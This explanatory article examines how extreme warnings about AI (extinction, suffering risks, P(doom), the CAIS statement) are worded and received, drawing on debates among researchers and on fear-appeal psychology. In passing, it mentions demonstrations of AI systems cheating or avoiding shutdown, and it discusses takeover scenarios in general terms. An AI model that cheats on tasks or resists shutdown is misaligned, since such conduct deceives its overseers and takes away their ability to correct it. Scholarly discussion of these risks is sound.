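# Extreme warnings about AI: how talk of death, suffering and digital hell is received

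## What an extreme warning about AI is

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence say publicly that it may kill every human being. A smaller number warn that it may keep people, or conscious minds running on computers, in endless suffering, which they consider worse. Such warnings circulated among specialists for years before reaching a wide public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Supporters consider them honest reports of a danger, while opponents see speculation, marketing, or a distraction from the harm AI already does. How the warnings affect the beliefs, priorities and conduct of the people who hear them is a separate question from how dangerous AI is.

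The warnings vary considerably. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a future in which "large numbers of humans are forced to endure intense and lasting pain" and an AI might also copy simulated minds and leave them in "states of agony".

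### Three outcomes and two technical terms

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI may kill all or nearly all humans. In lasting suffering under AI, people survive but live in pain they cannot escape, ruled by a system or its owners who are too powerful to overthrow. In digital hell, the suffering happens inside computers, and the victims would be simulated people or "uploads" made by scanning human brains. This scenario depends on the controversial assumption that such software could feel anything.

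Specialists mostly use broader terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Harm short of annihilation must be permanent to qualify. Bostrom would class a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime as "endurable", though horrible, because humanity could recover. A regime that nobody could ever remove would qualify as existential even if it killed no one. Calling AI an existential risk is therefore vaguer than saying it may kill us all, though many listeners will take the two to mean the same thing.

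The term for the suffering scenarios is s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as the risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks already had a "hellish" level of severity, beyond death, but he put no concrete outcomes under it. Sotala and Gloor filled it in:

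| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | theft of a car | death | long torture, then death |
| Everyone | thinning of the ozone layer | extinction | a global hellscape |

To support the claim that some things are worse than death, Sotala and Gloor cite a study of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or confinement to bed as worse than dying. They add that some people with adverse conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. This is decent evidence about individuals, but Sotala and Gloor extend it to civilisations only by analogy, as they acknowledge.

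An s-risk is a risk of more suffering than there has been in all of history. It is doubtful that eight billion people in misery for a generation would meet that threshold, since the comparison includes every past famine, plague and atrocity. Yet an s-risk need not affect most people. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and in a population that large, the suffering of a tiny fraction could exceed all past suffering even if everyone else flourished. S-risks and existential risks therefore overlap but are not the same, and a warning about human misery under AI may concern neither.

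### Severity, vividness, certainty, sincerity

People who complain that a warning is "extreme" may be objecting to how bad the outcome is (severity), how concretely the speaker describes it (vividness), or how probable the speaker makes it sound (certainty). They may also suspect that the speaker does not believe it (sincerity). These four can vary independently. "Global hellscape" labels the worst outcome in the table without describing it. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* describes Cortés torturing Aztecs to break their will and leaders picturing their own children in pain, yet it rates suffering as less likely than extinction. It stresses suffering anyway because doing so "might be more effective for influencing elite opinion". Since it openly chooses this emphasis for effect, a reader can object to the choice without accusing anyone of lying.

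Sincerity is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Coxon complained that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice their fear in private. Two of his former colleagues publicly backed him. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. These people are well placed to know, but a few colleagues' impressions don't show what the industry as a whole thinks.

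An example shows how the four differ. Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave a similar personal estimate in reply to Coxon's post, putting the chance above 10% within the decade. The researcher speaks plainly by saying "10%". Saying "We will all die" is an exaggeration, because the researcher thinks survival is nine times as likely as death. Speaking only of "significant challenges" softens the warning. The phrase is literally true, but most listeners would think of lost jobs or unreliable chatbots. "AI could kill us all" is harder to classify because it conveys the severity but not the odds. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can say it truthfully, and so can someone who believes it is one in a million.

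The same warning can be a plain statement or an exaggeration, depending on what the speaker believes. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance", so his "everyone will die" is close to a plain report of his opinion. A person who privately put the chance of this at 60% would be softening their view by saying "10%".

A warning can be plainly worded and still be extreme. The usual measure of a risk multiplies the loss by its probability, so a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, cite this formula but argue that it is hard to apply to existential risks, because nobody can verify or falsify the futures in question. They also find frequent "rhetorical escalation" in this literature, with phrases such as "going rogue"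 and "gaining the upper hand". Their objection concerns how much weight a figure like 10% deserves, not whether a speaker who believes that figure should state it.

### P(doom)

The number in the example is what researchers informally call P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, not a figure calculated from past cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the meanings of "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the widely different estimates of two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

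Comparing two such figures requires knowing which outcome each covers, by what date, and whether it assumes that someone builds an AI of superhuman ability. Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction within ten years. AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Hubinger's figure is twice the median, but it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period, so his estimate of the risk is probably more than twice the median researcher's.

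### The CAIS statement

The best-known extinction warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." It gives no date, does not explain how the extinction would come about, and proposes no policy. In the terms above, it is as severe as a warning of death can be but hardly vivid, and it gives no probability.

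The statement's lack of detail made it easy to sign. Signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did AI professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

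The organisers thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier and to create common knowledge, meaning that experts who were worried would also know that many others were. People could help with both by signing, without committing themselves to any estimate of the risk. The list is therefore good evidence that eminent people thought the risk worth naming, but not of how large they thought it was. The headline of the press release immediately made a stronger claim than the statement did. The statement ranks extinction from AI with nuclear war as a priority, whereas the headline put the *risk* "on scale with nuclear war".

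### What a warning can do

A warning can have five effects on the people it reaches, roughly in this order:

1. They notice it (attention).
2. They come to think the outcome possible, or likelier than they did (belief).
3. They rank it higher among the problems that need solving (priority).
4. They vote, protest, donate, legislate or regulate because of it (political action).
5. They think better or worse of the person who gave it (trust).

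Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Attention is the easiest step to measure and perhaps the least informative. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views; Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million; Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The messages were similar, but Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed, since most Americans had turned against new data centres. He also points to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for how a claim comes to seem more plausible just by being repeated. This can happen to a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no evidence that he was more credible than Sharma, and it does not show that his readers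 believed him.

People can believe a risk is real without treating it as a priority. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts held both opinions.

Acting on a warning takes more than believing it. The reporter Emily Forlini (2026) had the impression that Coxon's post had left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But such remarks are easy to make. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's wording to the European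 Parliament in September 2023. In California, the governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harms from AI that the center had helped to draft. People can also act without believing the warning. In one poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates, and a voter could oppose a data centre for that reason without having any view on extinction.

A speaker can gain a huge audience but lose the trust of part of it, which affects how people receive the next warning. Axios reports a common accusation from critics that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour the companies already in the lead.

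### Audiences and camps

The most important audiences are the general public, AI researchers and public officials, and they start with different views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of between 40% and 60% beforehand, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard audience was self-selected, and the questions differed slightly. Still, a speaker who said "10%" would have sounded reassuring there and alarming at many machine-learning conferences. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, sorted speakers into "doomsayers", who talk of safety and extinction; "reformers", who talk of ethics and of present harms such as biased policing; and "warriors", who talk of national security and China. The labels are partisan, since Schneier and Sanders side largely with the reformers,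 and they leave out the small suffering-focused camp to which Sotala and Gloor belong. They also hide a split among the doomsayers between people who sign warnings while building the technology and people such as Yudkowsky, who refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger. Lennard (2026) restates the reformers' complaint in her title, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, regards much of this as a quarrel between natural allies. He would like those who fear doom to raise dangers the public is "willing to hear about", and their critics to recognise doom as their own worries taken one step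 further.

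## The arguments for and against saying it plainly

Others besides Carlini have suggested that those who fear doom should talk about dangers the public accepts more readily. After the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, hired a communications manager in 2023, several people advised the new manager to be diplomatic, stay within respectable opinion, build credibility and not risk it by being weird. MIRI (2024) rejected this advice in the strategy it published a year later.

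MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Laws usually involve compromise, which MIRI expects would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive. It believes officials will act strongly enough only once they understand that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, "including their children". It also thinks audiences are numb to political talk and can tell when they are being manipulated. And it sees a need to speak plainly because many people at more cautious organisations agree with it in private but say something weaker in public. It accepts that it "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term".

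PauseAI, a protest movement that wants an international halt to building more powerful AI, has a similar rule. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* forbids "tactical self-censorship", because if every organisation softened its message, nobody would be left to tell the truth. But it also tells members to emphasise uncertainty. They should not say that AI will take over, or name a year when it will arrive, only that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon. Both organisations speak plainly about how bad the outcome could be, but they differ on how certain to sound, and much of the opposition to plain speaking is about sounding too certain.

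### Honesty

One argument for plain speaking is moral. If AI may kill the listener, the listener has a right to know, and a speaker who believes this but talks only about deepfakes is withholding it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, argues for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). In the discussion under the essay, he proposes testing whether speakers have named what they think is the key issue. "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes, provided the speaker believes it. Someone who fears superintelligence but says only that terrorists should not get help with bioweapons fails. So does someone who thinks the danger is substantial but argues that even a very small chance would deserve attention. The test concerns content rather than manners, and Soares is happy for a speaker to tell a senator that they need not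 agree and can work together on other things.

One reply is that a duty not to mislead still leaves speakers free to choose their subject. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and of mass unemployment at 60% can give a talk about unemployment without deceiving anyone, but would deceive people by naming unemployment when asked for the worst danger. Many cases fall between these two. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, suggested judging them by whether the speaker's average statement, weighted by how visible the speaker tries to make it, would inform someone who knew nothing about the subject.

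Bensinger thinks Anthropic fails to speak plainly about the danger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but he gave that number in an interview, when asked. When he spoke to lawmakers, he described the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" and recommended approaching them through more imminent ones. Bensinger calls the difference a "candor gap". The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that people like Amodei don't call the situation hopeless because they don't think it is. Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to. It seems right that a chief executive can believe his company may succeed and still tell the public how large the danger is. But Bensinger picked examples, as he accuses Anthropic's defenders of doing, and did not measure how candid the company is on average.

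The honesty argument also has a practical side. Soares writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, that arguments sound slightly "off" when speakers base them on concerns they consider secondary. Listeners then conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. This would be a reason to avoid softening the warning even for someone who saw nothing wrong with doing so.

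### Confidence

Soares's best-known claim is that audiences copy the speaker's attitude. A speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill us all invites others to treat the belief as shameful. Listeners are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as obvious and serious. This assumes that people who can't assess an argument themselves look at how the speaker behaves.

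Soares's main anecdote comes from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that he had a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe humanity "completely off the map", starting in perhaps three years. He was already worried, so the dinner doesn't show that bluntness persuades. As one commenter pointed out, it is evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them. It does support the narrower point that people worried about AI can underestimate what officials are ready to hear.

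The book's endorsements are his other evidence. Of seven national security professionals the authors approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with some remote personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to celebrities got few answers, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. A commenter who welcomed the essay found this evidence "only moderately convincing", since authors naturally try to collect strong blurbs. The evidence also lacks a comparison, because nobody sent the same readers a milder book.

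The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the US Defense Department's AI centre. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, but he called for prudent steps against worst-case outcomes and said the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Apparently the blunt warning had not put him off, even though it had not convinced him.

### The wrong remedy

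A softened warning may also win support for a policy that doesn't address the danger. Rules against deepfakes, for example, would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Soares doubts that the world will arrive at an adequate response by chance if it isn't discussing the problem. He also doesn't think there is time to start with familiar problems and spend many years working up to the subject of extinction.

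Soares uses SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic harms that the governor vetoed, as his test case. He had advised its drafters to name the extinction threat and ask for strong rules. By his account, the final bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks this made politicians suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report. He cites Ted Cruz, who said AI regulation would put "artificial roadblocks" in the way of competition with China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thinks they saw an attempt to capture an ordinary industry because nobody had told them of a greater danger.

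One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. A commenter asked who would have supported a stronger bill after opposing this one, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be *less* likely to pass but to do more to improve the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. His argument for candour in legislation therefore rests on its effect on beliefs and priorities, and candour may lose votes in the short run.

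Others argued that a modest law is still worth having. One commenter thought SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover even though it fell far short of what was needed. Another compared it to climate policy, where a person can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still vote for solar subsidies. The two sides disagree about whether a weak law leads to stronger ones or takes their place. Soares fears it takes their place, because such a bill leads people to believe that annual reports can more or less deal with the problem.

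The most concrete testimony came from a campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI and at first believed in the indirect route. The campaigner hoped to recruit people through any concern about AI and expected them to come to care about extinction later, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner now wants to lead with extinction in everything, including a protest over Google DeepMind's broken commitments. The account is honest, but the campaigner doesn't know why the approach failed, and artists are only one audience. Surveys that try out messages about jobs and children are a better test of the indirect route.

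### Making it safer to speak

The organisers of the CAIS statement hoped the signatures would show worried experts how many others were worried too. MIRI and Soares make the same argument about speech in general, using the term "Overton window" for the range of opinions a person can voice and still be taken seriously. MIRI says it wants to "shatter" the window, and it asks people who have kept quiet about the risk to start by talking to their friends and families, since each open statement should make the next one easier.

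Soares found members of Congress who praised the book privately, but none who would endorse it in public, as one would expect if fear of standing out were keeping people quiet. His friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the window was, but cautioned that bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. A co-author of a policy report written mostly in 2023 supported this in the comments, describing strong resistance behind the scenes at that time to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work). By 2025, the co-author said, whole government offices took AGI seriously.

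But the change in Washington may not be due to brave speakers. One commenter attributed it almost entirely to AI itself getting better. Soares thought this was partly true but overstated, since congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. He gave at least as much weight to demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown, and suspected that blunt people had done much of the work of bringing these to Congress's attention. More capable AI, alarming demonstrations and franker speech all arrived over the same two years, so anecdotes can't show how much each contributed. Audiences can also become less receptive again. A commenter recalled that Greta Thunberg's angry speech on climate change had an impact in 2019 and thought that would be impossible today.

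### Sounding absurd

The opposing worry is that extinction by AI sounds crazy, and that people who warn of it will lose the credibility they need for everything else. Jeremy Gillen, quoted by a commenter under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, explains why sensible people might react this way. They constantly meet wild claims, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes and alternative medicine, and lack the time or expertise to examine each one, so they rely on rules of thumb that let them ignore them all. Claims about new technology have a particularly poor record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats AI doom as one of many widely expected technological apocalypses and looks for a common pattern in how such ideas spread, but accepts that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning.

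The commenter who quoted Gillen was especially afraid of "Pascal's mugging", philosophers' name for an argument that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should override everything else. Many listeners have learned to treat it as a trick. Soares agreed, but thought that people who believe the danger is substantial bring this reaction on themselves when they retreat to "even a small chance". Understating the odds to sound moderate can make the message sound more like a trick.

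Soares and PauseAI also answer the charge of absurdity by appealing to authority. PauseAI tells members to show people expert surveys, because people's gut response is to dismiss such an extreme scenario. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Appeals to authority work better for some claims than for others. Signatories of the CAIS statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority, and a speaker who uses their names to support "everyone will die" is citing them for a claim most of them never endorsed. A commenter added that officials hear contradictory claims from experts all the time, so a speaker who can't explain the danger won't persuade them by listing eminent people.

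How concretely a speaker describes the danger may matter as much as how large they say it is. One commenter imagined a lawmaker listening to two bad speeches. In the first, the speaker describes tiny robots converting the universe into paperclips. In the second, the speaker says AI companies should face the same scrutiny as vaccine makers but won't say what might go wrong, for fear of sounding like science fiction. The commenter thought the best speech was somewhere between the two, and that most people were far too close to the second. If that is right, a speaker could sound less absurd by leaving out the robots while still warning of extinction.

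Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. Marcus complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI made governments covet the technology and start using unreliable systems in war. MIRI has faced a similar accusation for years, that early warnings drew investors and founders into AI. Bensinger calls this a myth and says that caution about speeding up AI has constrained nearly everything he has written at MIRI. Whatever the truth about MIRI, a warning that AI could defeat all of humanity also implies that AI is extremely powerful, and some listeners will want it for that reason.

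### A badge of identity

When people associate a claim with a group, they may judge the claim by whether they like the group. A commenter who reads the technology forum Hacker News had the impression that people there mocked AI risk mainly to attack effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and has funded much AI safety work. Plain speaking could make this worse by forcing everyone to take a side.

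In the discussion under Soares's essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that courage should extend to calling AI developers evil. He wrote that people who claim an industry is endangering all children but won't condemn those who work in it look as though they don't mean it. When another participant objected that this would polarise things, Miller agreed and said now was the time for it. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, found the comparisons with Nazis that followed abhorrent and said they did not make him want to talk to the people making them. He added that radicals often delay the causes they support. An Anthropic employee, who put the chance that his own work was a terrible mistake at about 25%, thought such language would seem disingenuous to anybody who met the people it described.

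Miller was taking Soares's reasoning about SB 1047 a step further: if a mild bill makes the fear look insincere, so do mild manners. But someone can say "this may kill us all", which describes a danger, without saying "you are evil", which judges a person. Soares himself treated the question of whether AI company staff are evil as a slide into pointless controversy, and PauseAI bars its members from party politics for a related reason. Mild language also doesn't reliably prevent polarisation. SB 1047 was framed without talk of extinction, and some politicians still treated AI rules as one more fight between business and regulators.

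### How sure to sound

Many people who accept most of Soares's advice reject his level of certainty. One commenter strongly agreed that speakers should not act ashamed, but did not believe that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". He wrote that a person could say just as confidently that there is a real existential threat and that society should do more about it. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also approved of confidence, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or considers them an idiot. Shlegeris tries to signal that some of his claims, such as that AI is a huge deal, are easier to accept than others, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or feign certainty.

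The objection becomes more serious when the audience assumes the speaker represents the field. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. In the debate around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk from AI at 1–10% and worried that the book would leave readers with a bad strategic picture. Soares doubted that many people who had studied the question thought the chance was really small. Commenters gave counterexamples, including the researcher Quintin Pope, who had reportedly put it at around 1%. Soares pointed out that he had allowed for exceptions.

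It would be unfair to call the authors dishonest. *The title is reasonable* argues that their years of consistent writing show they believe their title literally. But a sincere statement can still leave a false impression of what other experts think. Speakers can easily prevent this by giving their own estimate and adding that most colleagues give a lower one. People can also find the warning useful without agreeing on the number. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris considered the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic danger for general readers, though he thought it left out critical counterarguments.

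Commenters also disputed how common timid speech is. Soares suspected that people who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% sound wishy-washy to officials and forget that either figure makes the situation reckless. Shlegeris said he knew of nobody who spoke without confidence for that reason. Another participant found this hard to believe and thought that few people consistently speak up when the stakes feel high. They were probably talking about different things, since Soares was complaining about mild claims, and a person can state a mild claim confidently.

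One commenter gave a respectable reason for holding back. Somebody who puts the risk at 25% may believe that a campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so "this should stop" would not be an honest summary of their view. He gave the example of Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to end. They were right in a sense, but they did not get what they wanted. Another participant answered that many such people privately wish AI development would stop, yet tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter conceded that he had sometimes done this and said he was trying to state the wish more often. For him, speaking plainly means saying both that he would like the race to stop and that he isn't sure any particular attempt to stop it would help.

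### The false alarm

The public can lose trust in someone who gives an accurate warning of extinction, but nobody would survive to see the warning proved right. Suppose a speaker says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and that figure is exactly right. There is still a 90% chance that this doesn't happen and the speaker seems to have raised a false alarm. If the risk stays the same and the speaker repeats the warning for three decades, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that extinction doesn't happen in any of them.

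Marcus warns that, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, premature alarm may lead people to ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the speaker is right and that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% is right. The table shows how far ten quiet years should lower the listener's trust in the speaker from 50%. It also gives the chance of two quiet years, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the decade.

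| Speaker's figure for the decade | Chance of two quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance that the speaker, not the sceptic, was right, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 90% | 48% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 63% | 10% | 9% |

A decade without disaster is strong evidence against someone who put the chance of one at 90%, but almost none against someone who said 10%. A couple of quiet years are weak evidence against either. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the blogger daveshap mocks the people who called for a six-month pause in March 2023, because two years later there had been no pause and "nothing bad happened either". But even someone who gave 90% for the decade would have thought two quiet years more likely than not. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, as most of those who warn about it believe, the early years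 are even weaker evidence.

The wording of a warning affects whether later events can refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies *if* somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody builds one doesn't test their claim. Coxon gives a date, "by the end of the decade", but says only what "could" happen and gives no odds. A decade without disaster could also mean that people heeded the warning and it worked. Listeners may ignore these distinctions and remember only that somebody predicted our deaths and the prediction didn't come true.

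Speakers can protect themselves by saying in advance what would change their minds. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the essay appeared. Its author admits having no precise definition of that condition, so anyone can decide afterwards that it was not met. Giving odds from the start is a simpler safeguard. A speaker who says "10%" has already told the audience that a quiet decade is the most likely result. But a low figure invites the suspicion of Pascal's mugging, while a high one makes a quiet decade look like a refutation. Any number will draw at least one of these objections, so the honest course is to give the number one believes and accept the objection.

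### Predictions that evidence could test

- **Confidence:** the same extinction warning, with the same stated probability, persuades more people when the speaker sounds assured than when the speaker sounds embarrassed.
- **Remedies:** people who hear about extinction become more willing to support a halt or a treaty, while people who hear about deepfakes or bioterrorism support only narrower rules.
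- **Safety in numbers:** after prominent people speak openly, public statements of concern increase by more than private concern does.
- **Absurdity:** an extinction warning lowers trust in the speaker compared with a milder warning from the same person, and vivid detail lowers it further.
- **Identity:** as the warnings become better known, belief in the risk divides increasingly along party lines or by attitude to the AI industry.
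- **Certainty:** people who hear "everyone will die" overestimate how many experts agree.
- **False alarms:** when a date passes quietly, speakers who sounded certain lose more trust than speakers who gave odds, and some of the distrust spreads to people who made no such prediction.

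## What research on fear and on other catastrophes predicts

The public has heard warnings about nuclear war and climate change for decades, and psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Most of the experiments concern dangers such as smoking, cancer and road accidents. People already know these dangers, have often seen someone suffer from them, and can do something about them the same day. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has no past case to think of and no obvious step to take, so the older findings may not apply to warnings about AI.

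### Threat and efficacy

One of the most widely used theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes what people do when they hear a threatening message:

1. They judge the threat, considering how bad it would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious and personal, they become frightened and look for something to do. They consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
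3. If efficacy seems high, they take the action, which Witte called danger control. If it seems low, they try to get rid of the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or turning against the speaker. Witte called this fear control.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* treats the split between danger control and fear control as the core of Witte's model. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach had identified three defences against fear in 1953, long before Witte: people avoided thinking about the topic, became aggressive towards the communicator, or forgot the message and played the threat down.

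A smoker who hears that cigarettes kill can stop smoking, but few of Coxon's readers could do much about the threat he described, which was as severe as a threat can be and exempted nobody. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction from any cause, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. In another of the paper's surveys, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. People seem to believe that extinction is preventable, but mostly by others. If Witte's model is right, a warning alone will push many of them towards denial, and adding a request for a signature or phone call will help only if they think it would make a difference.

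*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for groups that work on existential risk, gives similar advice. It recommends finding out what an audience can do before deciding what to tell it, and calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal. A better one would be to inform people so that they choose careers that reduce the risk. That goal suits students better than the general public, most of whom will not change careers.

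### What the experiments found

The main test of these ideas is a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015). *Appealing to Fear* combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, a more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, which is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who received the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message had no effect.

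Fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. In one experiment in the collection (Wong and Cappella, 2009), the threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) but a large effect when it was high (0.81). Still, Tannenbaum and colleagues found "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired on average, even without a statement about efficacy. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Witte's model, in which fear without efficacy achieves less but does no harm. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples had enough levels of fear to test this.

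The average may not apply to AI, for several reasons. The participants' mean age was 23, and most experimenters measured the results on the same day. The recommended action usually benefited the person taking it, as a tetanus vaccination does, and fear appeals were more effective when people had to act only once. Signing a petition against superintelligence is also a single act, but it protects the signer only if a great many other people sign and governments respond. Campaigning for years is more like exercising regularly, which fear appeals are less effective at encouraging.

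The effect of a warning may also depend on whom it threatens. MIRI wants officials to think of their children. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, also part of the meta-analysis, a threat to the listener's family had a large positive effect (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), and a threat to the listener personally had a negative one (−0.52). These results fit MIRI's approach, but each group had fewer than 30 people, all men, and differences this large can easily arise by chance in groups that small.

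Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* contrasts the favourable view with that of Kok and colleagues, who think such appeals work only in very rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination. They found that the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Fear appeals can backfire in this way even if their average effect is zero or positive.

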